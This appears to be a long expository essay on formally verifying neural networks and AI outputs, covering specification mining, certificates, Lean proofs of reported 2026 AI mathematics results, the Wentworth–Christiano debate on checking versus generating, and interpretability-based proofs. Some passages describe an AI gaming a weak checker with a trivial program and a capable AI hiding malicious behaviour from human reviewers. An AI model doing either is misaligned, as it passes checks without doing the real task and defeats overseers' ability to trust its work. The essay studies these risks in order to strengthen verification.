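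The algorithm receives recordings of good and bad behaviour and looks for the smallest formula that is true of every good recording and false of every bad one. Without the limit on size, the task would be trivial, because a formula could list the places where the good recordings differ from the bad ones. That formula would fit the examples but would not help to judge new behaviour. One common method uses a logic solver to check whether any formula of size 1 fits, then size 2, and so on until one does. A formula's size is the number of distinct parts it contains, counting the whole formula as one.

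Neider and Roy give an example with one good and one bad sequence of three symbols, which could describe a lift:

- **Good:** idle, idle, doors close, idle, lift moves, idle
- **Bad:** idle, idle, lift moves, idle, doors close

A mining tool called Scarlet extracts the formula F(close ∧ F(move)), which means that the doors close at some point and the lift moves after that. But several other formulas fit the same two recordings:

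| Formula | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| X X close | The third event is the doors closing | 3 |
| idle U close | The lift only idles until the doors close | 3 |
| (¬move) U close | The lift doesn't move until the doors close | 4 |
| F(close ∧ F(move)) | The doors close at some point, and the lift moves later | 5 |

A search for the smallest formula would return one of size 3, such as the first two in the table, neither of which is a sensible rule for lifts. Another good recording, in which the doors close second and the lift moves third, would eliminate the rule about the third event. Scarlet's formula sounds better, but it permits a lift to move with its doors open, then close them and move again. A lift engineer would probably want the formula of size 4.

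More examples would help, but examples of bad behaviour can be hard to get. Neider and Roy point out that recording unsafe behaviour in cars or medical devices may endanger people. If every recording shows good behaviour, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which permits everything. Some methods therefore look for the most restrictive formula up to a given size, but that formula may forbid a harmless event that is missing from the recordings.

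Real recordings can also be mislabelled, so some methods let the formula misclassify a few of them and minimise the proportion it gets wrong. This is much like minimising average error in training, and it also tolerates rare but serious failures.

Engineers can reduce these problems by supplying part of the formula themselves. They might fix the form "whenever ?, then at the next moment ?" and let the algorithm fill in the blanks from the data. This method lies somewhere between the first reply and the third, because the engineers choose the kind of rule they want.

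### The regress

Every learned specification raises the question of whether it is correct. The stop-sign detector g is a trained network for a task that nobody can define in pixels, so Leucker's objection applies to g as much as to f. Proving g correct would require another definition of a stop sign, and if that came from a third network, the same question would arise.

Cheng and colleagues made this problem explicit. Their proof assumes that the additional network, which recognised every bend in the training pictures, also recognises every bend in all other pictures. If it doesn't, there is some probability γ that a picture shows a bend to the right and the network fails to recognise it. The proof doesn't cover such pictures, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. If γ is one in a thousand, a camera that takes 20 pictures a second would produce such a picture every 50 seconds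 on average. The car may well steer correctly on these pictures, but the proof doesn't establish that it will.

In practice, engineers stop the regress by testing g on pictures that people have labelled. Like testing a model under Kästner's proposal, this can only estimate how often g errs.

Supporters can reply that f and g are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They did not test whether this makes the errors independent. Suppose it does, and each network misses 1% of stop signs for unrelated reasons. Then g detects nearly all the signs that f misses, and the verifier can reveal faults in f by returning one of these signs as a counterexample.

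They are less help once a proof succeeds. The proof establishes that f brakes whenever g returns "yes", so the only stop signs f can still ignore are ones that g also misses. If neither set of training pictures included snow, for example, both networks might miss snow-covered signs, and the verifier would find no disagreement.

Engineers can still put an upper limit on shared failures by testing g. If g misses at most 1% of stop signs, then f misses at most 1% too. But they could get a similar figure by testing f on the same pictures. The proof adds more when many systems share one specification. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks. Such a body could test one stop-sign detector on far more pictures than any manufacturer could collect, and every manufacturer could then verify its own network against that detector.

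The additional network in Cheng and colleagues' method is much less independent, because it reads values that the Audi network has already computed. If the earlier layers discard information, neither network can use it. When the researchers tried to recognise vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, the additional network did little better than chance. They suspected that the Audi network had discarded information about those vehicles because its own output didn't need it.

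A different reply is that the concepts in the specification can be simpler than the task. Recognising a stop sign is easier than driving, and people can label pictures of stop signs quickly and mostly agree. This makes g easier to test than f. But the formula covers every possible picture, including noise on which g may return "yes" for no good reason, so a sensible f could fail the check because of a picture that no camera will ever take. Xie and colleagues' autoencoder makes such failures less likely, but it is another trained network that someone has to trust.

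Human inspection offers the best chance of ending the regress, but it works only when the result is a readable formula. A lift engineer would immediately reject "the third event is the doors closing". Scarlet's formula would take more thought, because it sounds right but permits a dangerous run. Neider and Roy count readability among the main advantages of temporal logic, but their survey reports no experiments on how reliably people notice such mistakes. A formula drafted by a language model needs the same care, because *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) places trust in the specification and the checker, not in the model. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) also warns that passing verification does not always mean success.

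Inspection also requires the words in the formula to have a clear meaning. A lift's controller records when the doors close, so "close" is unambiguous, but a car has no such record of when a stop sign comes into view. An engineer can read and agree with the rule "whenever a stop sign is in view, brake", but the car still needs a detector like g to check the rule on a camera picture.

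## Fourth reply: check each output instead of the network

The stop-sign rule needs a trained detector to check it, but for some tasks a programmer can write a reliable checker in a few lines. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand might divide it by each prime in turn, and would find the first factor, 83, on the 23rd try. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Supporters of the fourth reply would therefore let a network search for answers and have a small, trusted program check each one. They deny premise 1 of the objection, that engineers train networks where nobody can state which outputs are correct, because people can define a factor exactly even when they have difficulty finding one.

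The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024) similarly argues in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that generative AI's unreliability matters much less when its answers are far easier to check than to produce.

As before, let R(x, y) be true exactly when y is a correct output for the input x. The network receives x and proposes y, and the checker evaluates R(x, y). If the result is true, the system returns y. If not, it asks the network for another attempt or reports that it has no answer. The system then satisfies:

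**for every x, if the system returns y, then R(x, y).**

The proof of this concerns only the checker, so nobody has to examine the network. The theorem would still hold if a random number generator replaced the network, although hardly any of the generator's answers would pass.

Kuper's clamp gives a similar guarantee, but it replaces a bad output with an acceptable one. A checker that rejects a wrong factorisation has nothing to put in its place, so the system may never return an answer. A mathematician can accept that, but a car approaching an obstacle needs an output. The checker also needs the right R. If R requires only that two whole numbers multiply to 8,051, 1 × 8,051 passes.

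### Certificates

Some answers are hard to check on their own. Someone told only that 8,051 is not prime has to search for a factor to confirm it, but someone also given the factor 83 can confirm it with one division. Here 83 is a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with an answer and lets a simple, trusted program check it.

A certificate can even support a claim about every alternative. Suppose a workshop has two machines and five jobs, which take 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 hours. A network's output puts the 7-hour and 5-hour jobs on one machine and the rest on the other, and addition confirms that both finish after 12 hours. The output also includes the claim that no timetable is faster. The total is a certificate for this claim, because the five jobs add up to 24 hours and two machines therefore need at least 12. This avoids comparing every way to divide the jobs between the machines, which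 would be infeasible with 50 jobs because there would be about 10¹⁵ ways.

That argument doesn't work for every list of jobs. Three 7-hour jobs add up to 21 hours, so the argument gives a minimum of 10.5 hours, but the best timetable takes 14. The certificate then also has to show that one machine must take two of the jobs. Harder claims need longer arguments, and the most general kind of certificate is a mathematical proof written out so that a computer can check every step.

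Verifiers for neural networks can also supply certificates. A counterexample is a certificate for the answer "no". For the small network with two ReLU units, the split at x = 0.5 and the bounds on each half form a certificate that y ≤ 1.5. Checking it would not require knowing how the split was chosen.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs of this kind. A user supplies a statement and a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that Lean reduces what people type to the axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows.

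For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has these steps:

1. By the definition of "even", the numbers are 2m and 2n for some whole numbers m and n.
2. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. By the definition of "even" again, 2(m + n) is even.

Each step cites a definition or a law that Lean already has. If the second step instead claimed that 2m + 2n = 2mn, no law would justify it and Lean would reject the proof, whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses of language models in *Prediction*. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He adds that the checker is a small amount of code that people have verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to slip through.

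A user can still leave a gap by writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so readers look for it first. They can also have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, in case someone has assumed the conclusion.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computation, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote what the company calls a "Lean certificate" for each argument. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten formal proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

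### The October 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release included many results without certificates. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. When a checker can discard failures, a low success rate wastes computing time but doesn't let errors through. But only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

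A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worried about possibly serious errors in the ones without Lean proofs.

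Human reviewers struggled with the volume and the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof of the same result would have let the colleague trust the theorem without reading the paper.

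A Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or interesting. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant. *Formalization of Erdős problems* mentions that Terence Tao solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős and formalised the solution, unaware that Erdős had already solved it himself.

### A one-sentence question and a 166-page proof

The Navier–Stokes problem is a case in which the statement is much shorter than the proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and they fit on two lines. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach a point where the equations break down. A Lean version also has to define terms such as "smoothly", but a specialist can still read the whole statement and judge whether it is the right one.

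OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. Its model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The manuscript runs to 166 dense pages. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

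A month later, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof and the manuscript don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, because its certificate is the Lean code. But someone reusing an intermediate result from page 90 of the manuscript can't rely on that certificate.

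Quanta Magazine describes a similar case involving a theorem by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, which gave other mathematicians confidence that it was true. But they had only begun to work out how the formal proof relates to Alpöge's.

### Programs delivered with proofs

AI systems can also produce a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. The proof covers every input the program can receive, so one successful check is enough for all later runs. The network that wrote the program is not used in those runs and does not need to be verified.

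People have produced a few verified programs without AI, but it took years of work. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* puts the initial work at 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and six for CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. When John Regehr and his students tested compilers on randomly generated programs, they found many bugs in the widely used GCC and Clang but very few in CompCert, and none in the part that the proof covered.

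Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper and so bring formal verification into ordinary software development. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The results in mathematics support him on one point, since a model can now write extremely long formal proofs. OpenAI's October 2026 proof about Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations in particle physics, is about a million lines of Lean, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Proofs about compilers use different techniques, but length alone no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

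Someone still has to write the specification, and, as the PDF format showed, much ordinary software doesn't have one.

### A sorted list of 42s

Even a familiar task can be easy to specify badly. The obvious requirement for a sorting program is that its output is in order. A program that ignores its input and returns a list of 42s meets this requirement. The table adds requirements one at a time and shows, for the input [5, 2, 5], a wrong output that still passes.

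| The output must … | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| be in order | [42, 42] |
| also have the same length as the input | [42, 42, 42] |
| also contain only numbers from the input | [2, 2, 2] |
| also contain every number from the input at least once | [2, 2, 5] |
| also contain each number exactly as often as the input does | None |

The last version, which requires an ordered rearrangement of the input, is a complete specification, but it doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one meets the specification, even though a list of 20 different numbers has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

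A weak specification often does little harm when a person writes the program, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may stop at the first program that passes. A program that always returns 42s is much easier to prove correct against a weak specification than one that really sorts. The specification therefore has to be stronger when the checker is the only safeguard than when the programmer already shares the goal.

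*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* recommends testing specifications before attempting a proof. Engineers can run a program on many random inputs and check whether the stated property holds each time. If the property fails, either it or the program is wrong. This catches specifications that are too strict but not ones that are too loose, because a correct sorting program will pass every row of the table. To find the loopholes, engineers also have to feed in wrong outputs and see which ones the specification accepts, as Huang and colleagues did with wrong maximums.

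People think of some requirements only after something goes wrong. Paul Kocher discovered that an attacker can work out a device's secret key from the time or power it uses to encrypt a message. A proof that the device always produces the correct encrypted text doesn't rule out that attack. Engineers can then require every encryption to take the same time and prove that the device meets this requirement too. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* compares verification to a ratchet, because engineers who keep their proofs up to date can add new guarantees without losing old ones.

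### True theorems that nobody asked for

Formal statements in mathematics can contain the same kind of mistake. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive", an AI can disprove the statement at once with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept this, because the statement as written is false, but it wouldn't be a disproof of Fermat's theorem.

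Lean's conventions can also mislead people. Dividing by zero gives zero in Lean, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 when both are natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it without warning.

The disagreement over the Yang–Mills proof is subtler. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to show that Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's model addressed the first part. A committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They could do this even though they said they did not fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page proof.

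Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved the wrong kind of existence. The official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap. In a simpler case, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an infinite sequence that closes in on some number. This proves that such a number exists but doesn't identify it, and another sequence from the same list might close in on a different number. Woit argues that OpenAI proved existence in roughly this sense and described the result misleadingly.

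His complaint is about what the theorem means, so checking the million lines again would not answer it. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the official description and decide whether it meets the conditions. That is still much less work than refereeing the proof. But experts took about two weeks to assess the definition of "exists", and at least one critic remained unconvinced, whereas "prime factor" can be defined in a line or two.

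### Tasks that have no checker

For many everyday uses of AI, nobody can write R. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) sets aside tasks that people judge by social norms or personal feeling. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the quality of an academic paper as something that takes a lot of work to check. A program can confirm that a summary has fewer than 200 words and that every quotation appears in the original, but a summary can pass both checks and still leave out the one finding that mattered. Career advice is even harder to check, since the person who takes it may not know for years whether it was good and will never find out how the alternative would have gone.

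Recognising pedestrians remains out of reach as well, since a reliable checker could replace the network.

Open-ended actions are also hard to check because their effects depend on the surroundings. If an AI agent proposes to reorganise a company's computer network, a reviewer can inspect the plan, but any check needs a prediction of the plan's effects. Proposals for a gatekeeper on an AI's actions try to supply that prediction.

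*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that expert review alone will not keep up as AI arguments go beyond what people can follow, which makes formal proof more important. But it doubts that people can delegate the decision about what to ask for, because knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human.

### Wentworth and Christiano on whether checking is easier

If checking an output were generally easier than producing it, people could still supervise much of this work informally. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how often checking is easier.

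Wentworth opened the argument with *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people's intuition that checking is easier comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, but Wentworth points out that this applies only to problems chosen because checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

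Even within NP, researchers can misjudge how hard it is to find a solution. In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which, as Hindustan Times explains, set a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a particular problem. The gap between finding and checking a solution is therefore smaller than many researchers had assumed, but it still exists.

Christiano replied that people can refuse work they can't check. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one that is too obscure to judge, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Another commenter put this in terms of proofs, saying that whoever writes the program should have to supply evidence that it halts. Requiring such a certificate deals with Wentworth's example. It also deals with a similar one from the same discussion, that multiplying two primes is easy but recognising the result as a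 product of two primes is hard, because the person who multiplied the primes can hand them over.

The demand is harder to meet when the claim is that something has no flaws. Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure, especially if its author is trying to hide a weakness. Christiano agreed that finding a hidden flaw can be very hard, but said confirming one is usually easy once somebody points it out. People could therefore use one AI to look for flaws in another's work. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same case in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying he would find it much easier to judge whether a reported bug is real than to search a whole code base for it.

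A commenter objected that this only helps with flaws the second AI reports. If it reports none, people still have no proof that the software is secure.

Christiano argued that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegating tasks to AI, noting that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either. Christiano is probably right about ordinary delegation, where people can correct mistakes later. But a meaningful chance of catching an error isn't verification in the formal sense, and it may not be enough when a single missed error would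 be disastrous.

They also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth said that people would usually fail to notice work that is too hard to check, so they can infer little from seeing few examples of it. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as when someone attacks a piece of software. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. This is some evidence for his view, but people wrote those entries, and a more capable AI might hide malicious behaviour better.

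In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth returned to the dispute with the example of household goods. He believes that most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them, because he didn't know what to look for. Software can have the same problem. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei says that engineers take years to write a site like Instagram, but that checking whether it works is quick. A few minutes of clicking can show that the photographs load, but not that the site keeps private messages private. Wentworth also says that formally specifying what he wants from a piece of code would take him at least as much work as writing the code.

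The household examples are consistent with the claim that checking is easier than producing, but they show that checking can still be too hard for the buyer. Finding the hidden faults in a fridge may take weeks, even though designing a better one would take much longer.

Wentworth's main example is choosing the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He calls this a problem outside NP, but a commenter replied that it isn't a problem in the computer scientist's sense, since nobody can describe a computation, however slow, that would solve it, which means it has no specification. Wentworth also imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that one fridge is best. Lean could check every step, but he doesn't think he understands his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct.

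## Does proving a property require understanding how the network works?

Wentworth can't get a useful proof about fridges because he can't state precisely what he wants from a fridge. But even when people can state a property precisely, they may not know how a trained network produces its outputs. The engineers behind ACAS Xu understood collision avoidance well enough to write rules for it, yet nobody needed to know what each of a network's 300 ReLUs was doing. A sceptic could drop Leucker's objection and accept a precise specification, but still doubt that anyone can prove that a system nobody understands meets it.

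In principle, a property can be proved without understanding how the network works. The hand-worked proof that y ≤ 1.5 used the network's weights and some arithmetic, and it would have been the same whatever the two units were for. Brute force requires even less insight, because a computer can run a network on every input if there are finitely many. The practical question is how large a network can get before these methods become too slow.

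### What search can do without insight

The tools in the 2026 verification competition received no explanation of how any of the networks worked. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, settled 1,551. It searches for a counterexample and then passes bounds through the layers, without splitting the problem into cases.

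People don't have to understand the proofs either. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. But someone has to trust the verifier, and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require a certificate for every property that a tool reports as proved.

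How a network computes its answer still affects how hard the proof is. A program called ReluSplitter turns a network into one that computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose states the bounds don't determine. Any property true of one is true of the other, but it is harder to prove for the new network.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One such image classifier in the competition labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct even if every colour value shifted by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a similar network trained to withstand shifts of up to 8, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Nobody had to understand how these networks worked to make them easier to verify. However, the stronger guarantee came with much lower accuracy, and verification could still be slow. Across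 six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

### From 13,000 parameters to trillions

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* puts the number for a modern AI system in the trillions, thousands of times more than VGGNet-16.

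The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some competition networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier has only two quantities to vary. The properties for VGGNet-16 allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A proof about one pixel in one photograph is very little evidence of how the classifier behaves in general.

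The gap is also wide for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One problem set uses two image-recognising transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. The networks label only about 60% of test pictures correctly. The property to be proved is local robustness, with each colour value allowed to change by 1 on the 255-point scale.

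Faster computers and better tools will probably narrow this gap, but no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Another problem set consists of networks built from logical puzzles that are among the hardest problems in NP, so that checking a network's property also solves the puzzle. Trained networks may still be easier to verify than these artificial ones, because training may have given them a structure that a proof can use.

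### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, an algorithm that people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing a network's internal structure leads to shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

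This task has a complete specification, so only the network is left to understand. The task has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. The models answered an average of 99.92% of them correctly.

Because the models make occasional mistakes, nobody could prove that they are right on every input. Gross and colleagues instead proved statements of this form:

**the model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b.**

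A proof that accuracy is at least b = 0.95 guarantees that the network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly, without identifying which ones. A bound of b = 0 is trivial to prove. The aim is to prove a bound close to the true accuracy with as short a proof as possible.

The researchers first worked out how one of the models finds the maximum, then confirmed that the others work the same way. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input contains 20 and 21, the 21 gets over three times as much attention as the 20, while a 10 gets almost none. The model then copies the number that receives the most attention. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses attention have little effect.

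They developed 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this knowledge. The table lists four of them, with proof length measured by the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the model works | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's division into attention, copying and a direct path | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
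| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simpler bounds | The same, without separating averages from small variations | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. For an input such as [7, 30, 12, 5], it checks only simpler inputs with the same maximum and last number, such as [7, 30, 7, 5] and [12, 30, 12, 5]. Attention combines the numbers by taking a weighted average, so if the model gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must also get the original input right. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ rather than 64⁴.

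An even shorter proof can't go through every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs use the fact that numbers well below the maximum get little attention. They group these numbers together and assume the most harmful one is present.

### Why the shorter proofs used more understanding

Brute force checks every case, but a shorter proof must show that the cases it skips can't change the conclusion. The shorter proofs do this by relying on facts about the model, for instance that attention depends on a number's size but hardly at all on its position.

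Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the values still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. Brute force left about 2³⁰ such values, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs 2¹² or 2¹³.

Understanding can also improve the bound without lengthening the proof much. The proofs in the last two rows of the table need about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. Like the first attempt in the hand-worked example, the weaker proof bounds two quantities separately even though both depend on the same number. The stronger proof takes out the average of one quantity, which varies a lot with the shared number, and bounds only the small remaining variation separately.

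The proofs are valid even if the researchers misunderstood the model. For each strategy, they proved that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this design, so a misunderstanding would weaken the guarantee but not make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations of networks, because a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. It adds that useful bounds generally require an explanation of the network's mechanism. The exception is brute force, which works only where it is feasible to run every input.

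The results support the modest claim that understanding made proofs shorter for one very simple kind of transformer. The models had a single layer and lacked some standard components of larger ones. Gross and colleagues also say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The short proofs were weak, and guaranteed only 70% accuracy for a model that is right 99.92% of the time.

### Errors that could all add up

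Much of that loss came from parts of the model that seemed to have no pattern, which Gross and colleagues call noise. The effects of this noise were small in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

Suppose the right answer scores 1 point higher than the next-best answer, and 1,000 leftover effects can each raise or lower that gap by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3, so the right answer stays ahead. If they all point the same way, they add up to 10. A proof must allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show that the effects don't all point the same way.

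Something similar happened with the small transformers. A simple approximation described the attention pattern well, but that pattern is the product of several tables of weights. When the researchers approximated each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect the same problem in other networks, because there may often be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

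The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the project, drew a stronger conclusion. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must account for every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those that don't help explain the network's behavior. Ruling out a harmful combination often requires proving that no pattern exists, which mathematicians find very hard. For example, they expect a tenth of π's decimal digits to be zeros because the digits appear random, but nobody had proved this when ARC made the argument.

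ARC argues that such proofs are difficult, but it doesn't establish that they are impossible. The comparison with unsolved mathematics has also weakened now that AI systems have solved several famous problems and written proofs a million lines long. But a proof about one network wouldn't normally carry over to the next, so each round of training would require a new one. A better prover can also only help if a manageable proof exists.

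### Heuristic explanations

ARC instead proposes assuming there is no pattern until someone points one out, then revising the estimate. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. For example, the heuristic estimate for π is that one in ten of its digits is a zero.

Researchers who study networks often reason this way already. In one image classifier, a unit that detects curves feeds into a later unit that also detects curves. To prove how the later unit behaves, researchers would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal. In practice, they assume none does unless someone finds one.

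ARC also applied the idea to the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but it estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds are. Unlike a proved lower bound, however, an estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

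If an explanation doesn't have to be a proof, people need another way to judge whether it is any good. ARC proposes measuring how surprising a behaviour remains once the explanation is known, and adding the cost of the explanation itself:

**total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.**

The unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit.

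ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. It is built from AND gates, which output true if both inputs are true; OR gates, which output true if at least one is; and NOT gates, which reverse their input. The circuit looks random, but it outputs true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
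|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, we treat each output as equally likely to be true or false, so 256 results of "true" carry 256 bits. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate outputs true for three of its four possible input pairs, so knowing this reduces the surprise of each "true" from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

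The two halves of the circuit use the same eight inputs. Comparing them shows a regular pattern in the NOT gates, which makes one half more likely to be true when the other is false. This raises the estimated chance that the whole circuit outputs true from 75% to 78.1%. Including the pattern takes another 15 bits, so the total barely falls.

The last observation is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together, the two patterns make one half the exact opposite of the other. A smaller circuit of the same kind is

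**(a AND b) OR (NOT a OR NOT b).**

If a and b are both true, the left side is true. Otherwise, the right side is true. The full explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise. It is also a proof, although most heuristic explanations would not be.

The earlier explanations were reasonable but gave the wrong answer. Someone who had noticed only the final OR gate would have expected about 64 of the 256 inputs to give false, but none do. New information can overturn a heuristic estimate even if the calculation was correct. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, as long as its model and specification are right.

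### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Whether it matters that an estimate can be overturned depends on what people use it for. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) focuses on behaviour too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

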